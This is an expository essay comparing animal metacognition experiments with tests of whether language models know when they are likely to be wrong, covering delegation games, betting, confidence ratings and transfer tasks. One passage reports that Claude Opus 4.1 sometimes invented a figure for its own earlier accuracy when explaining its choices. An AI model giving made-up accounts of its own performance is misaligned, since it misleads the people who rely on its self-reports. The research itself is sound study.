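The forced tests also allow an estimate of how the partial monitor would have done on the tests it declined. It would get 60 of 100 forced tests right, and it got 43 right on the 60 tests it chose to take. The other 17 right answers must therefore belong to the 40 tests it declined. That is an accuracy of about 43%, so it declined some tests it could have passed.

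This calculation assumes that being forced to take a test doesn't affect a monkey's performance. A monkey that would have preferred to decline might be frustrated or try less hard, which would lower its accuracy on forced tests and exaggerate its advantage on chosen ones. The trials without a picture avoid this problem because the evidence comes from the monkey's choice to take or decline the test.

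### How a stopwatch could do as well

A subject can have a large advantage on chosen tests without consulting its memory. Suppose half of a monkey's tests come after a short delay, when it is right 85% of the time, and half after a long delay, when it is right 35% of the time. Its forced accuracy is again 60%. If it decides by the length of the delay alone, taking every test after a short delay and declining every test after a long one, its accuracy on chosen tests is 85%.

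The remedy is to compare chosen and forced tests with the same delay. The monkey that goes by time alone then shows no advantage, because it is right on 85% of short-delay tests, whether chosen or forced. The monkey whose results Crystal reproduces still had an advantage at the same delay, so elapsed time can't be the whole explanation.

However, the comparison only removes cues that the experimenter holds constant. Hampton mentions noises in the room, itches and grooming, any of which might distract a monkey from the picture and later prompt it to decline the test. Some pictures may also be harder to remember than others. If an observer could predict the monkey's errors from such cues, the monkey could learn to use them the same way.

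### Rats judging the length of a noise

Crystal and his colleague Allison Foote adapted Hampton's design for the 2007 rat experiment that Jozefowiez and colleagues modelled. A rat heard a noise that was either short (2 to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 to 8 seconds). Two holes then usually lit up. If the rat poked its nose into one, two levers appeared, one for "short" and one for "long", and pressing the correct lever earned six food pellets. Poking its nose into the other hole cancelled the test and earned three pellets. On forced trials, only the hole that led to the test lit up.

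The three rats declined tests on the harder noises more often, and their accuracy on these noises fell further when they had to take the test. Crystal and Foote had expected both results from an animal that can tell when it doesn't know the answer.

The rats could have learned to decline noises of medium length because these had earned them less food. Comparing chosen and forced tests at the same duration might seem to rule this out, because if a rat declined half of the 3.62-second noises by habit, the half it accepted should be no easier than the half it declined.

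But a rat responds to how long a noise seems, which varies from trial to trial. Suppose a 3.62-second noise seems 3.62 seconds long on average, with a standard deviation of half a second. The rat answers "short" if the noise seems shorter than 4 seconds, but when it has a choice, it declines the test if the noise seems to last between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds. It is right on 78% of forced tests and 91% of chosen tests, because it has declined most of the trials on which the noise seemed longer than 4 seconds. For a 2-second noise, which hardly ever seems longer than 3.5 seconds, having a choice makes almost no difference to accuracy. These invented numbers give the same general pattern as the rats' results.

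The response-strength model that Smith and colleagues published in 2008 works in much the same way. In simulations, it declined difficult tests and was more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. Crystal had planned to test whether his rats would decline appropriately with new stimuli, but he concluded from this model that the existing evidence could be explained without metacognition.

His concession is reasonable, but the rats' results may still be evidence that they use private information. If a rat does better on chosen tests than on forced tests at a single duration, and no other public cue explains the difference, it must be using information that someone with a stopwatch lacks, such as how long the noise seemed on that trial. That impression is private, but it is about the noise, and the rat could have it without registering that its answer is likely to be wrong.

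### Weak memories and what to call them

Crystal reports that he and Foote applied a similar model to Hampton's monkeys in 2009. In it, the memory of a picture weakens exponentially with time. If the memory starts at a strength of 1, its strength after t seconds is

S(t) = e^(−t/τ)

where τ sets how slowly it fades. Declining has a constant strength, and the monkey takes the test only if its memory is stronger than that. With some random variation in memory strength, the model declines more often after longer delays and gets more chosen tests right. When there has been no picture, the strength of the memory is close to zero, so it declines. The model therefore accounts for all of Hampton's main results, and Crystal considers it an explanation without metacognition.

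Yet a monkey that worked like this would decline because its memory was weak, which counts as introspection in Hampton's sense. The two researchers could therefore agree that memory strength controls the monkey's choice and still disagree about whether to call that metacognition. For Crystal, metacognition would have to be a process in addition to memory and learning, and he wants its supporters to specify the stages of that process in a computational model. Hampton has become less tentative about the monkeys, writing that some of their metacognition appears to depend on introspection of private mental states (Hampton, 2019).

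The model allows for more self-knowledge in the memory tests than in the rats' tests, because the strength of a memory is a fact about the monkey. A noise that seems to last 4 seconds is a poor guide to which lever is right, but the rat can use it without any information about itself.

In 2010 David Washburn and colleagues disrupted a macaque's memory with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which disturbs activity in part of the brain with magnetic pulses. The monkey declined more memory tests when the pulses had impaired his memory. The pulses can change what a monkey remembers without changing the picture or the delay. But they also click and can be felt on the scalp, so the useful comparison is with pulses that sound and feel the same but leave memory intact. The result also needs repeating because it comes from one animal.

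### Remembering which picture came first

A monkey could handle the extreme case of a missing picture just by detecting whether it has any recent memory at all. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, tested whether monkeys can also judge how well they remember a relation between two pictures.

Six macaques each saw five photographs in a row, drawn from a collection of 6,000. Half a second after the last photograph, two of the five reappeared, and the monkey had to touch the one that had appeared earlier. On two thirds of the trials, the monkey could accept the test by touching a tick or decline it by touching a thumbs-down symbol. On the rest, only the tick appeared.

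A right answer earned two pellets and declining earned one. A guess between two pictures is right half the time, so guessing earned one pellet on average, the same as declining. Declining could still be worthwhile because an error led to a 10-second time-out. The researchers also adjusted how many touches each monkey needed to collect its pellet after declining, so that no monkey declined nearly always or hardly ever. The overall rate of declining is therefore little evidence of the monkeys' confidence, and the informative result is which tests they declined.

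The monkeys were more accurate when more photographs had separated the two test photographs in the list, and they declined fewer of these easier tests. They were also more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. No one could tell from the two test photographs alone how far apart they had been. Someone with a recording of the whole list could, but the monkey had to rely on its memory of the list.

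Templer and colleagues checked whether the monkeys might have been using their own hesitation as a cue to decline. The monkeys took longer to decline (about 1.57 seconds) than to accept (1.37 seconds), but these times did not vary reliably with the number of photographs between the two in a pair. Hesitation is therefore unlikely to explain why the monkeys declined harder pairs more often. It could still have helped them decide which pairs of equal difficulty to decline, since they were slower on the trials they declined.

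The monkey could see the test photographs while deciding whether to take the test, but touching them had no effect until it accepted. This prevented direct competition between touching a photograph and touching the thumbs-down symbol. But the monkey could still waver between the photographs before deciding. In his 2009 review, Hampton questioned whether another study with visible test stimuli measured prospective judgement, and the same doubt applies here.

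The monkeys might also have judged how strongly they remembered each photograph, without remembering the order. The researchers had tested this possibility for the order task itself in earlier work. If monkeys simply chose the photograph they remembered less well, they should have preferred a new photograph to one from the list, but they chose the one from the list. If overall memory strength mattered in the 2018 experiment, how often the monkeys declined might have depended on whether the two photographs came early or late in the list, but there was no reliable difference. This is weak evidence, because there were only six monkeys and the difference in one of the three comparisons fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

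### The Delegate Game

The closest counterpart for language models is the Delegate Game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. Each model first answered a set of questions with no option to delegate, and these were its forced tests. In the game itself, it could answer a question or delegate it to a teammate, and its goal was to maximise the number of questions the team got right. The prompt included a record of the teammate's results on 50 earlier questions. If the teammate is right with probability t, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is greater than t.

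Because a language model does not remember earlier conversations, an experimenter can give it the same question once as a forced test and again with a choice. The experimenter can then check whether the model answered each delegated question correctly when forced to, whereas for monkeys we can only estimate average accuracy on the tests they declined. This check is imperfect because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. When models chose to answer during the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their earlier ones.

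The questions came from two sets, 447 graduate-level science problems and 500 obscure factual questions, each with a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Ackerman controlled for features that might make a question look hard, including its subject, its length, the type of answer and, for the science problems, human ratings of difficulty. For models that provided token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. These controls serve the same purpose as comparing a monkey's chosen and forced tests at the same delay.

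He then calculated *partial correlations*, which measure how closely two things are related after removing what the control variables can explain. Many models tended to answer the questions they had got right earlier and delegate those they had got wrong. But across 17 models and four sets of questions, the largest partial correlation between correctness and the decision to answer was 0.3, so correctness explained at most about 9% of the remaining variation in a model's decisions (0.3² = 0.09). Few models showed the effect on all four sets, though newer models generally did better.

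Correctness is a rough measure of what a model could detect, since it can guess correctly or be confidently wrong. Ackerman therefore also used the *entropy* of the token probabilities from the forced tests, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of a model's answer probabilities is 2 bits if it gives each of four answers 25%, and about 0.24 bits if it gives one answer 97% and the others 1% each. Most of the models whose token probabilities were available were more likely to delegate questions on which their entropy had been high. The partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which means that entropy accounted for about a quarter of the remaining variation in delegation.

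This is better evidence of private information than the correlation with correctness. However, the entropy might also reflect some feature of the question that Ackerman didn't measure, just as a monkey's memory might reflect a noise in the room. He acknowledges that developers may have trained some models to know which types of question they are bad at. He considers this unlikely to explain all the results, partly because models from several developers succeeded and did just as well on obscure facts, where such training seems less likely.

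### Using the wrong cues

The models often relied at least as much on how hard a question looked as on their own uncertainty, and they sometimes took features of easier questions as signs of difficulty. Several were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy. A subject that had learned from its own errors should not make this mistake, so these choices may reflect ideas about difficulty found in text generally.

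OpenAI's models also had a strong preference for answering, and nearly always answered more often than they should have, given the teammate's record. Other models gave inconsistent reasons for their decisions. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, estimated the teammate's accuracy fairly well but sometimes made up a figure for its own. It claimed to have got 22% of the earlier questions right in one case, where it delegated, and 64% in another, where it answered.

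The team's score shows how much use the models made of what they knew. Suppose a model and its teammate are each right on half of the questions. If the model delegates exactly the questions it would get wrong, and the teammate gets half of those right, the team scores

50% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

If a model delegates at random, the team scores 50%, the same as either player alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team outscored both players on any set of questions. Its team beat the better player by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science problems and by 8.6 on the short-answer factual questions. Most teams scored well below their better player, so delegation usually lowered their scores.

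A model that prefers answering to delegating could rank the questions well by difficulty and still delegate too few of them, so a poor team score doesn't prove that it lacks information about its own accuracy. In Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini did much better on chosen tests (43% right, against 22% when told to guess), but without controls for surface cues we can't tell how much of that advantage came from the model's own uncertainty.

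### Choosing before answering

In the main version of the Delegate Game, the model either gives an answer or produces a symbol that means "delegate". If no answer has a high probability, the model may produce the symbol by default, through response competition. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness.

Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate. If it chose to answer, it received the question again and answered it. Among selected models that had done well in the main game, decisions generally still tracked entropy after he controlled for surface cues, but less closely. Competition may therefore have contributed to the original result, though Ackerman also suggests that the awkward instructions may have confused the models. The control is weaker than Hampton's in one respect, because the model has the whole question when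 it decides and could begin to work out an answer.

In his simpler game, which had no teammate, models gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and could pass. Their decisions depended more than in the Delegate Game on how hard a question would be for people in general. When models were asked directly for their confidence, their answers were also usually more closely related to surface cues and less to entropy. The type of uncertainty response a test uses can therefore affect whether a model appears to monitor itself.

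Ackerman's *Second Chance Game* tests whether a model can anticipate what it would answer. Ackerman gives the model a question from the forced tests and tells it that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer. To choose a different one, the model has to work out what it probably answered. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman compared the results with those from a version that described the earlier response only as lost in transmission.

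Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but the best improved only about half as much as they could have. Ackerman checked whether the models might have been choosing at random, picking implausible answers or adding noise to their choices. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of these strategies could explain. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 tended to answer too often in the Delegate Game, so anticipating an answer and deciding whether to trust it may be separate abilities.

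The 17 models came out between February 2024 and August 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Newer models did better within Ackerman's sample, so his correlations may underestimate what current models can do. But higher accuracy alone would not show this, because a model can learn more facts without getting better at choosing which questions to delegate.

### Invented people as missing pictures

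A question about an invented person is the nearest equivalent of Hampton's trials without a picture. A model cannot have learned the answer, so it should abstain. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic made up the name Michael Batkin and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport he plays. The model replied that it could find no record of him.

A model could get this right just by detecting that the name is unfamiliar. That is useful, but familiarity is an unreliable guide to knowledge. When the same researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he had not written. A monkey could make a similar mistake if it remembered seeing a picture but not which one. Asking about real people whose names a model recognises but whose details it doesn't know is therefore a stricter test than asking about invented names.

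Tests with invented names also cannot show that a model has privileged access to its own knowledge. Every other model lacks the information too, so an observer model could predict the abstention from its own unfamiliarity with the name. Researchers could avoid this problem by teaching invented biographies to only one of two copies of a model. That copy could then answer questions about them, while the other would be in the position of a monkey that had been shown no picture. Researchers could also vary how often each biography appeared in training, much as Hampton varied the delay. Forced tests would then help them check whether each copy declines the questions it would fail.

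## Bets and confidence ratings made after the answer

A subject makes a *retrospective judgement* after answering but before learning whether it was right. Every trial therefore produces both an answer and a sign of confidence, so the experimenter can check directly whether the subject was more confident when it was right.

Asking for confidence after the answer also rules out response competition, because the subject is no longer choosing between answering and pressing a decline button. But by then the subject has also had the chance to notice its own hesitation. Scientific American's *Dicey Proposition* raises the possibility that a monkey bets well by linking a long pause with not knowing the answer.

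People's confidence is also more informative after they respond. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, had people work on anagrams, decide whether a suggested word was the solution, and rate their confidence before or after deciding. Confidence always correlated with accuracy, but less closely when people rated it before deciding. Responding may therefore give people extra information about their accuracy, possibly including how much they hesitated.

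### Monkeys that bet tokens

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, had two rhesus macaques bet on their memories. A monkey saw six pictures one at a time, then had to find one of them in a display of nine. After touching a picture, it chose between a high-risk and a low-risk icon. A high bet won or lost three tokens, and a low bet earned one. Ferrigno and colleagues later used the same payoffs.

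Suppose a monkey is right on 60% of trials, which is below the 2/3 at which high and low bets earn the same on average. Betting high every time earns an average of 0.6 tokens per trial (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3), and betting low every time earns 1. A monkey that bet high after every right answer and low after every wrong one would earn 2.2 (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1).

The monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Their bets correlated strongly with their accuracy, according to a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, *Monkeys’ Ability to Reflect on their Thoughts May Have Implications for Infants*.

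Hesitation could explain part of this result. Middlebrooks (2011) reports in *Neuronal correlates of metacognition in primate frontal cortex* that Kornell and colleagues found the monkeys bet high less often after slow responses, but that speed could not account for all of the betting. Hampton still listed behavioural cues as a possible explanation in his 2009 audit. A monkey might notice things about its own behaviour that response time does not fully capture, such as its hand moving towards one picture and then another.

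### Bets on eye movements

*Metacognition in monkeys during an oculomotor task* (Middlebrooks and Sommer, 2011) used a betting task with fewer cues of this kind. Two macaques sat with their heads fixed and responded only with their eyes, so they could not use a hand's position to remember their choice. While the monkey looked at a central spot, a dim target appeared in one of four places, followed 17 to 67 milliseconds later by masks in all four. The monkey had to keep looking at the spot until it disappeared half a second to a second later. It then looked at where the target had been, and finally bet by looking at a red or a green target.

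A high bet earned five drops of juice after a right answer, but only a five-second time-out after a wrong one. A low bet earned three drops after a right answer and two after a wrong one. Ignoring the time-out, a high bet is better when

5p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 1/2

As the interval before the masks grew, accuracy rose from about 30% to 70% and the share of high bets from about 35% to 60%. A monkey could produce this pattern by betting on the length of the interval, which is a public cue. The researchers therefore compared bets after right and wrong answers at the same interval. For one monkey, 100 trials at the shortest interval looked like this on average:

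| | High bet | Low bet |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 23 | 9 |
| Wrong | 15 | 53 |

It bet high after 72% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. If it had relied on the interval alone, both figures would have been about 38%.

The researchers summarised the bets with the *phi correlation*, which is 0 if bets are unrelated to accuracy and 1 if every right answer gets a high bet and every wrong answer a low one. It was 0.48 for one monkey and 0.74 for the other, and hardly changed with the interval. Middlebrooks considers this similar to the skill shown in the token study.

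The researchers also tested whether the monkeys used their own reaction times to decide how to bet. Both monkeys moved their eyes sooner when they were right, one by 18 milliseconds and the other by 11, so speed could have been a useful cue. If they had used it, their right answers should have been faster before high bets than before low ones, but the differences were only 4 to 5 milliseconds and not statistically reliable. There was no reliable difference among wrong answers either.

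This is better evidence against hesitation than the token study provides, but reaction time in this task leaves out much of the decision. It was measured from when the central spot disappeared, and by then the monkey had already had at least half a second to decide. The monkey might have sensed during that wait that the decision was difficult, but no one could have seen this from outside, so it would count as a private state.

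*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* supports the conclusion about speed with a later experiment, in which monkeys wagered time instead of juice. Their response times did not normally predict their wagers, but they did when the experimenters disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. Monkeys can apparently use their own speed as a cue, but do not always rely on it.

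Middlebrooks also considers whether a monkey bet low whenever it had not seen the target. He thinks this unlikely, partly because such a monkey could have broken off the trial and started a new one. But the target may look fainter on some trials than on others, even at a constant interval, and a monkey that bet according to how faint the target looked would produce much the same results. The target's apparent faintness is private to the monkey, like the rats' impression of how long a noise lasted, but it is information about the stimulus and not about the monkey's answer.

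One monkey's training record shows that it learned to bet well through reward. Its phi correlation stayed near zero until about the thirteenth day of training on the full task, then rose and levelled off around the twenty-third. Associative learning can explain how the monkey learned what the bets were for, but by the end of training its bets depended on information that tracked its accuracy even when the interval was the same.

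### Appetite for risk

Two monkeys with equally good memories may bet differently because one dislikes gambling. Suppose a cautious monkey values juice by the square root of the amount, much like the rats in the model by Jozefowiez and colleagues. The payoffs in the eye-movement task then make a high bet worthwhile when

√5 × p > √3 × p + √2 × (1 − p), or p > 0.74

A monkey that is neutral about risk would bet high whenever it was more than 50% sure of its answer. If it were 65% sure, it would bet high, but a cautious monkey that was equally sure would bet low, so how often an animal bets high is a poor measure of its confidence.

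A very strong preference for one bet can also hide any monitoring. In one phase of Beran and Friedlein's experiment, eleven monkeys consistently bet high and three capuchins consistently bet low, perhaps because these three especially wanted to avoid the longer time-out. Another capuchin, Nala, bet high on about 20% of trials when she had to bet right after seeing the picture, but on about 95% when the bet came ten seconds later. The monkeys as a group were no more accurate with the later bet, so Nala's bets probably reflected when the bet was offered rather than her memory.

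Researchers compare a monkey's bets after right answers with its bets after wrong ones because a constant appetite for risk cannot make it bet high more often after right answers. A varying appetite could produce this pattern if it rose and fell with accuracy. For example, a monkey might both see the target better and bet more boldly when it is alert. Middlebrooks doubts that arousal played a role because every trial required the same sequence of actions, but alertness could still vary between trials that require the same actions.

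Payoffs can remove the effect of risk appetite if both bets are equally risky. Suppose one icon earns X drops of juice only if the answer was right, and the other earns X only if it was wrong. If u is the value of X to the monkey, it should choose the first icon when

p × u > (1 − p) × u, or p > 1/2

The value u cancels out, so a cautious monkey and a bold one have the same threshold. But a monkey could answer wrongly on purpose and then bet on its error. To prevent this, right answers need to earn something extra, as in the eye-movement task, where a low bet earned one more drop after a right answer than after a wrong one.

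### When a model judges its own answer

Most language models do about the same amount of computation for each token, so they have no reaction time to notice, but their hesitation appears in the text. When a user asks a model how sure it is of an answer it has just given, the model's input includes the question, the answer and often its written reasoning. If the answer contains "possibly" or the reasoning changes direction three times, the model can state low confidence on that basis. The wording is a public cue, because any other model could do the same from the same text.

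The model may still use private information, because it can recompute how strongly it favours each answer. This is easier to detect with a bare answer such as "B", which contains no hedging. Researchers could also add or remove hedges in a longer answer, while keeping the answer itself the same, and see whether the model's confidence changes.

The rating scale also affects the results. Dai (2026), cited in Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), found that models' metacognitive sensitivity changed substantially when the scale ran from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, because models favour round numbers.

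### GPT-4 and 87 people

Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, compared 87 people with 87 runs of GPT-4 on general knowledge about Japan. There were 20 questions in each of three formats. For example, one question asked whether Lake Biwa is the largest lake in Japan, another offered four lakes to choose from, and a third was open-ended. After each answer, the person or model gave a confidence level from 0% to 100%. The last column below is the area under the type-2 curve, where 0.5 is chance:

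| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Type-2 area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, two choices | 73% | 72% | 78% | 57% | 0.70 |
| People, four choices | 73% | 70% | 77% | 51% | 0.76 |
| People, open-ended | 52% | 56% | 74% | 36% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4, two choices | 87% | 95% | 96% | 91% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4, four choices | 88% | 97% | 96% | 99% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, open-ended | 78% | 93% | 96% | 85% | 0.78 |

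GPT-4 answered more accurately than people but was overconfident in every question format, whereas people's average confidence was close to their accuracy. Its metacognitive sensitivity was not reliably different from theirs on two-choice and open-ended questions, even though its ratings covered a much narrower range. On four-choice questions, GPT-4 was slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that it lacks robust metacognitive abilities compared with people, or at least that its metacognition works very differently.

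The four-choice result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. At 88% accuracy, GPT-4 got two or three of the 20 questions wrong in each run. If these were mostly the same questions every time, one or two that it repeatedly got wrong with high confidence could have pushed the area below 0.5. Repeating the test 87 times does not solve this, because it is more like testing one person 87 times than testing 87 people.

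GPT-4 is also an old model, released in 2023, and much stronger models had replaced it by the time the researchers ran it in December 2025. Yoshizawa and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cash and colleagues that included GPT-4o and versions of Claude. Those models also tended to be overconfident, but their confidence separated right from wrong answers at least as well as people's did.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

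Cacioli tested 20 more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After each answer, he asked the model whether it wanted to keep or withdraw it, and whether it would bet on being right. His main measure was

P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

A model that withdrew 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones would score 40 percentage points, the difference between the two rates. Across five groups of tasks, eight models averaged at least 15 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average at 39. Its scores ranged from 8 on one group to 93 on another. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong.

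Cacioli reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and selective withdrawal, which suggests that the two measures are almost unrelated. He describes their rankings as roughly inverted, but this correlation does not suggest that more accurate models monitor themselves worse.

The questions about keeping and betting did not mention payoffs, and a model responding as if only right answers counted should keep every answer. The Gemini models may therefore have had information about their errors but no reason to use it. Cacioli acknowledges that the choice may partly measure response style. Steyvers and Peters make a similar point about people, whose apparent overconfidence or underconfidence can be the best policy given their rewards and goals.

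Payoffs may also explain why judgements made before and after answering differ. In another task, models could answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli takes this as a sign that Sonnet monitors its answers afterwards but does not regulate its behaviour beforehand. But even if a hint guaranteed success, answering directly would be better whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Sonnet's average credit of 0.91 suggests that its chance of being right was usually well above that.

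### How reasoning text affects confidence

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its answers can become more accurate but its token probabilities less informative. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found this in several vision-language models. In one example, the correct answer was 2 inches, but the model's reasoning converged on 3. As it did, the probability of "3" rose sharply and ended up higher than when the model answered without reasoning.

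By the time the model gives its answer, the reasoning has usually made clear what the answer will be. The probability of the answer then mostly measures how well it fits the reasoning. The overall chance of an answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose a model reasons its way to "3" on 60% of attempts and to "2" on the other 40%, and each time gives 99% probability to the answer it reached. On any single attempt it looks almost certain, even though another attempt would often produce a different answer. A researcher who samples ten answers can see the uncertainty, because about six will be "3" and about four will be "2".

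Welch and colleagues found that this kind of agreement, measured over ten sampled answers, remained a reliable guide to accuracy and often improved when models reasoned. Steyvers and Peters point out a similarity to the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind are consistent.

The results for stated confidence are less clear. When Welch and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were correct, reasoning had mixed effects on how informative the replies were. They cite a study by Yoon and colleagues in which reasoning improved the calibration of text-only models' stated confidence. Both findings could be right, because a model's stated confidence can reflect doubts in its reasoning that no longer affect the probability of the final answer.

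Cacioli's results include two comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones from the same developer. The ordinary version of one Qwen model withdrew wrong answers 29.5 percentage points more often than right ones, while the reasoning version kept nearly all its answers. With DeepSeek, the reasoning model withdrew more. The ordinary V3.2 kept 98% of its answers on one group of tasks, whereas the reasoning model R1 withdrew more than 90% on all five groups, although nearly all its answers were right on four of them. Cacioli suspects that R1's reasoning raised enough doubts to make it withdraw answers by default. Most of the answers R1 withdrew were correct, so its frequent withdrawals alone are not evidence that it knows its limits.

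## Transfer to new tasks

Researchers have used generalisation tests, which change the task but keep the decline response, to argue that animals monitor a private state. The reasoning goes:

1. If declining depends on particular stimuli, it should fail when the stimuli change.
2. If it depends on an internal state that any hard task produces, it should carry over to a new task at once.
3. An animal that declines the right tests as soon as the task changes is therefore probably responding to an internal state.

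### Problems with the premises

The first premise is true only if the old cue is missing from the new task. A monkey that has learned to decline when two circles are almost the same size might also decline when two squares are almost equally bright, because the options look alike in both tasks.

The second premise assumes that doubt is similar from task to task. A faded memory may have little in common with difficulty telling two shades of grey apart, and a monkey could monitor both without treating them as the same thing. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* found that monkeys' ability to judge their own performance was partly specific to the type of task. Animals also often fail to transfer skills that have nothing to do with metacognition. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across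 Cognitive Domains* describes a capuchin that had learned to solve a trap problem but failed when the experimenters rotated the trap by 180 degrees.

Even if both premises hold, the internal state might not be the cause of transfer, because an animal can behave in the same way across tasks. A monkey that wavers between similar circles will probably also waver between photographs it has forgotten. If it has learned to decline whenever it wavers, it will do so in the new task at once. Response competition can carry over in the same way if the decline button appears alongside the possible answers.

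How strongly a successful transfer supports monitoring of a private state depends on whether the animal could have used its own hesitation as a cue. As an invented example, suppose an animal that monitors a private state has a 60% chance of transferring immediately, and one that relies on the old stimuli has a 10% chance. A success then multiplies the odds in favour of the private state by 6 (0.6/0.1). If the second animal can also use its own hesitation, its chance might be 50%, and a success multiplies the odds by only 1.2 (0.6/0.5). A failure is weak evidence against the private state in either case, multiplying the odds by 0.44 (0.4/0.9) without the hesitation cue and by 0.8 (0.4/0.5) with it.

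### Monkeys with new problems and new bets

When a monkey chooses between two unfamiliar objects, only one of which earns food, it has to guess on the first trial but may know the answer on later ones. David Washburn, Smith and Wendy Shields tested monkeys on problems of this kind in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response* (2006). The monkeys had already learned to decline trials in other tasks, and they declined less often on later trials than on the first. The researchers concluded that monkeys can use a symbol as a general sign of uncertainty.

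However, a monkey that declined whenever it saw unfamiliar objects would produce the same result, because the objects on a first trial are visibly new. Experimenters could check this by letting the monkey get used to the objects beforehand without letting it learn which one earns food.

In Kornell, Son and Terrace's 2007 study, two monkeys learned to bet tokens on their perceptual judgements before betting on their memories. Their bets tracked their accuracy in the memory task from the start, which rules out a habit of betting high on particular images. But a rule such as "bet high after a quick answer" would have worked in both tasks.

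### Making a memory weaker or stronger

In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2012) tested whether monkeys would decline a memory test more often when a change weakened their memory and less often when a change strengthened it. Six macaques watched an experimenter hide two raisins under one of four cups. After a delay, they could choose a cup or decline by sliding open a panel that always hid one raisin. Choosing a cup therefore yielded more raisins on average only if the chance of being right was above 1/2.

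Templer (2009), in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, an earlier account of this work, gives the rates of declining:

| Change to the test | Declined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No raisins hidden under any cup | 96% | 31% when raisins were hidden |
| Delay of 96 seconds | 91% | Under 1% after 3 seconds |
| Raisins shown twice before the delay | 33% | 56% when shown once |

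The monkeys already declined more often in the first session that included trials without raisins under the cups. Two of them never chose a cup on those trials, so they could not have learned to decline by finding it empty. Showing the raisins twice tested whether the monkeys declined whenever something unusual happened. If so, they should have declined more of these trials, but they declined fewer.

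These changes also helped address the possibility that the monkeys might have been responding to the location of the food in the original task. There, they did better when the food was under one of the two nearer cups and declined more often when it was under one of the two farther cups. Within each pair of cups, they were no more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. However, location cannot explain why they declined less after seeing the same cup baited twice.

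Templer and Hampton conclude that the monkeys privately assessed their memories. The results do suggest that memory strength controlled whether the monkeys declined, but the cups and the panel were available at the same time. Response competition could therefore produce all three results in the table, and changing the task does not rule it out.

### From size and brightness to memory

Brown, Templer and Hampton (2017) published a longer series of transfers that included a control for this. Brown (2015) describes it in detail in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*. Twelve macaques first learned to find a circle of a particular size among three others. On the hardest trials, all four circles were identical, and the computer chose the "right" one at random. A right answer earned two pellets, and declining to answer earned one. Eight monkeys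 learned to decline more of the hardest trials than the easiest. The other four never did and left the study.

Brown then moved the monkeys to five new tasks, and analysed only the first session in which they could decline:

| New task | Monkeys | Declining in the first session |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 8 | No reliable relation to difficulty; two monkeys declined every test |
| Length of an arc | 7 | More on the hardest trials than the easiest, but the overall trend fell just short of significance |
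| Rotation of a dot pattern | 7 | Reliably more on harder trials |
| Memory, with the test visible | 7 | Reliably more after longer delays |
| Memory, before seeing the test | 6 | Varied with delay, but the difference between the shortest and longest delays fell just short of significance |

The second premise does not predict this gradual improvement. Brown suggests that the monkeys began by relying on visible cues, which were easier to notice. As they practised more tasks, links to particular stimuli weakened and a link to a shared private state grew stronger. The monkeys may also have become less surprised to see the decline symbol in a new place.

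The monkeys could have learned a shared public cue instead of monitoring their own uncertainty. In all four perceptual tasks, the options on the hardest trials were identical to one another, so a monkey could do well by declining whenever no option stood out. That rule would not help in the memory tasks, which showed the same four pictures on every trial.

An associative learner might still transfer to the memory tasks because the monkeys had practised remembering the pictures for at least 20 sessions before they could decline. Suppose a monkey had learned that it was right 80% of the time after short delays and 40% after long ones. With two pellets for a right answer, answering would earn an average of 1.6 pellets after short delays and 0.8 after long ones. If the monkey had learned in earlier tasks that declining earned 1 pellet, it would decline after long delays from the first trial,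 even if it had never linked long delays with declining.

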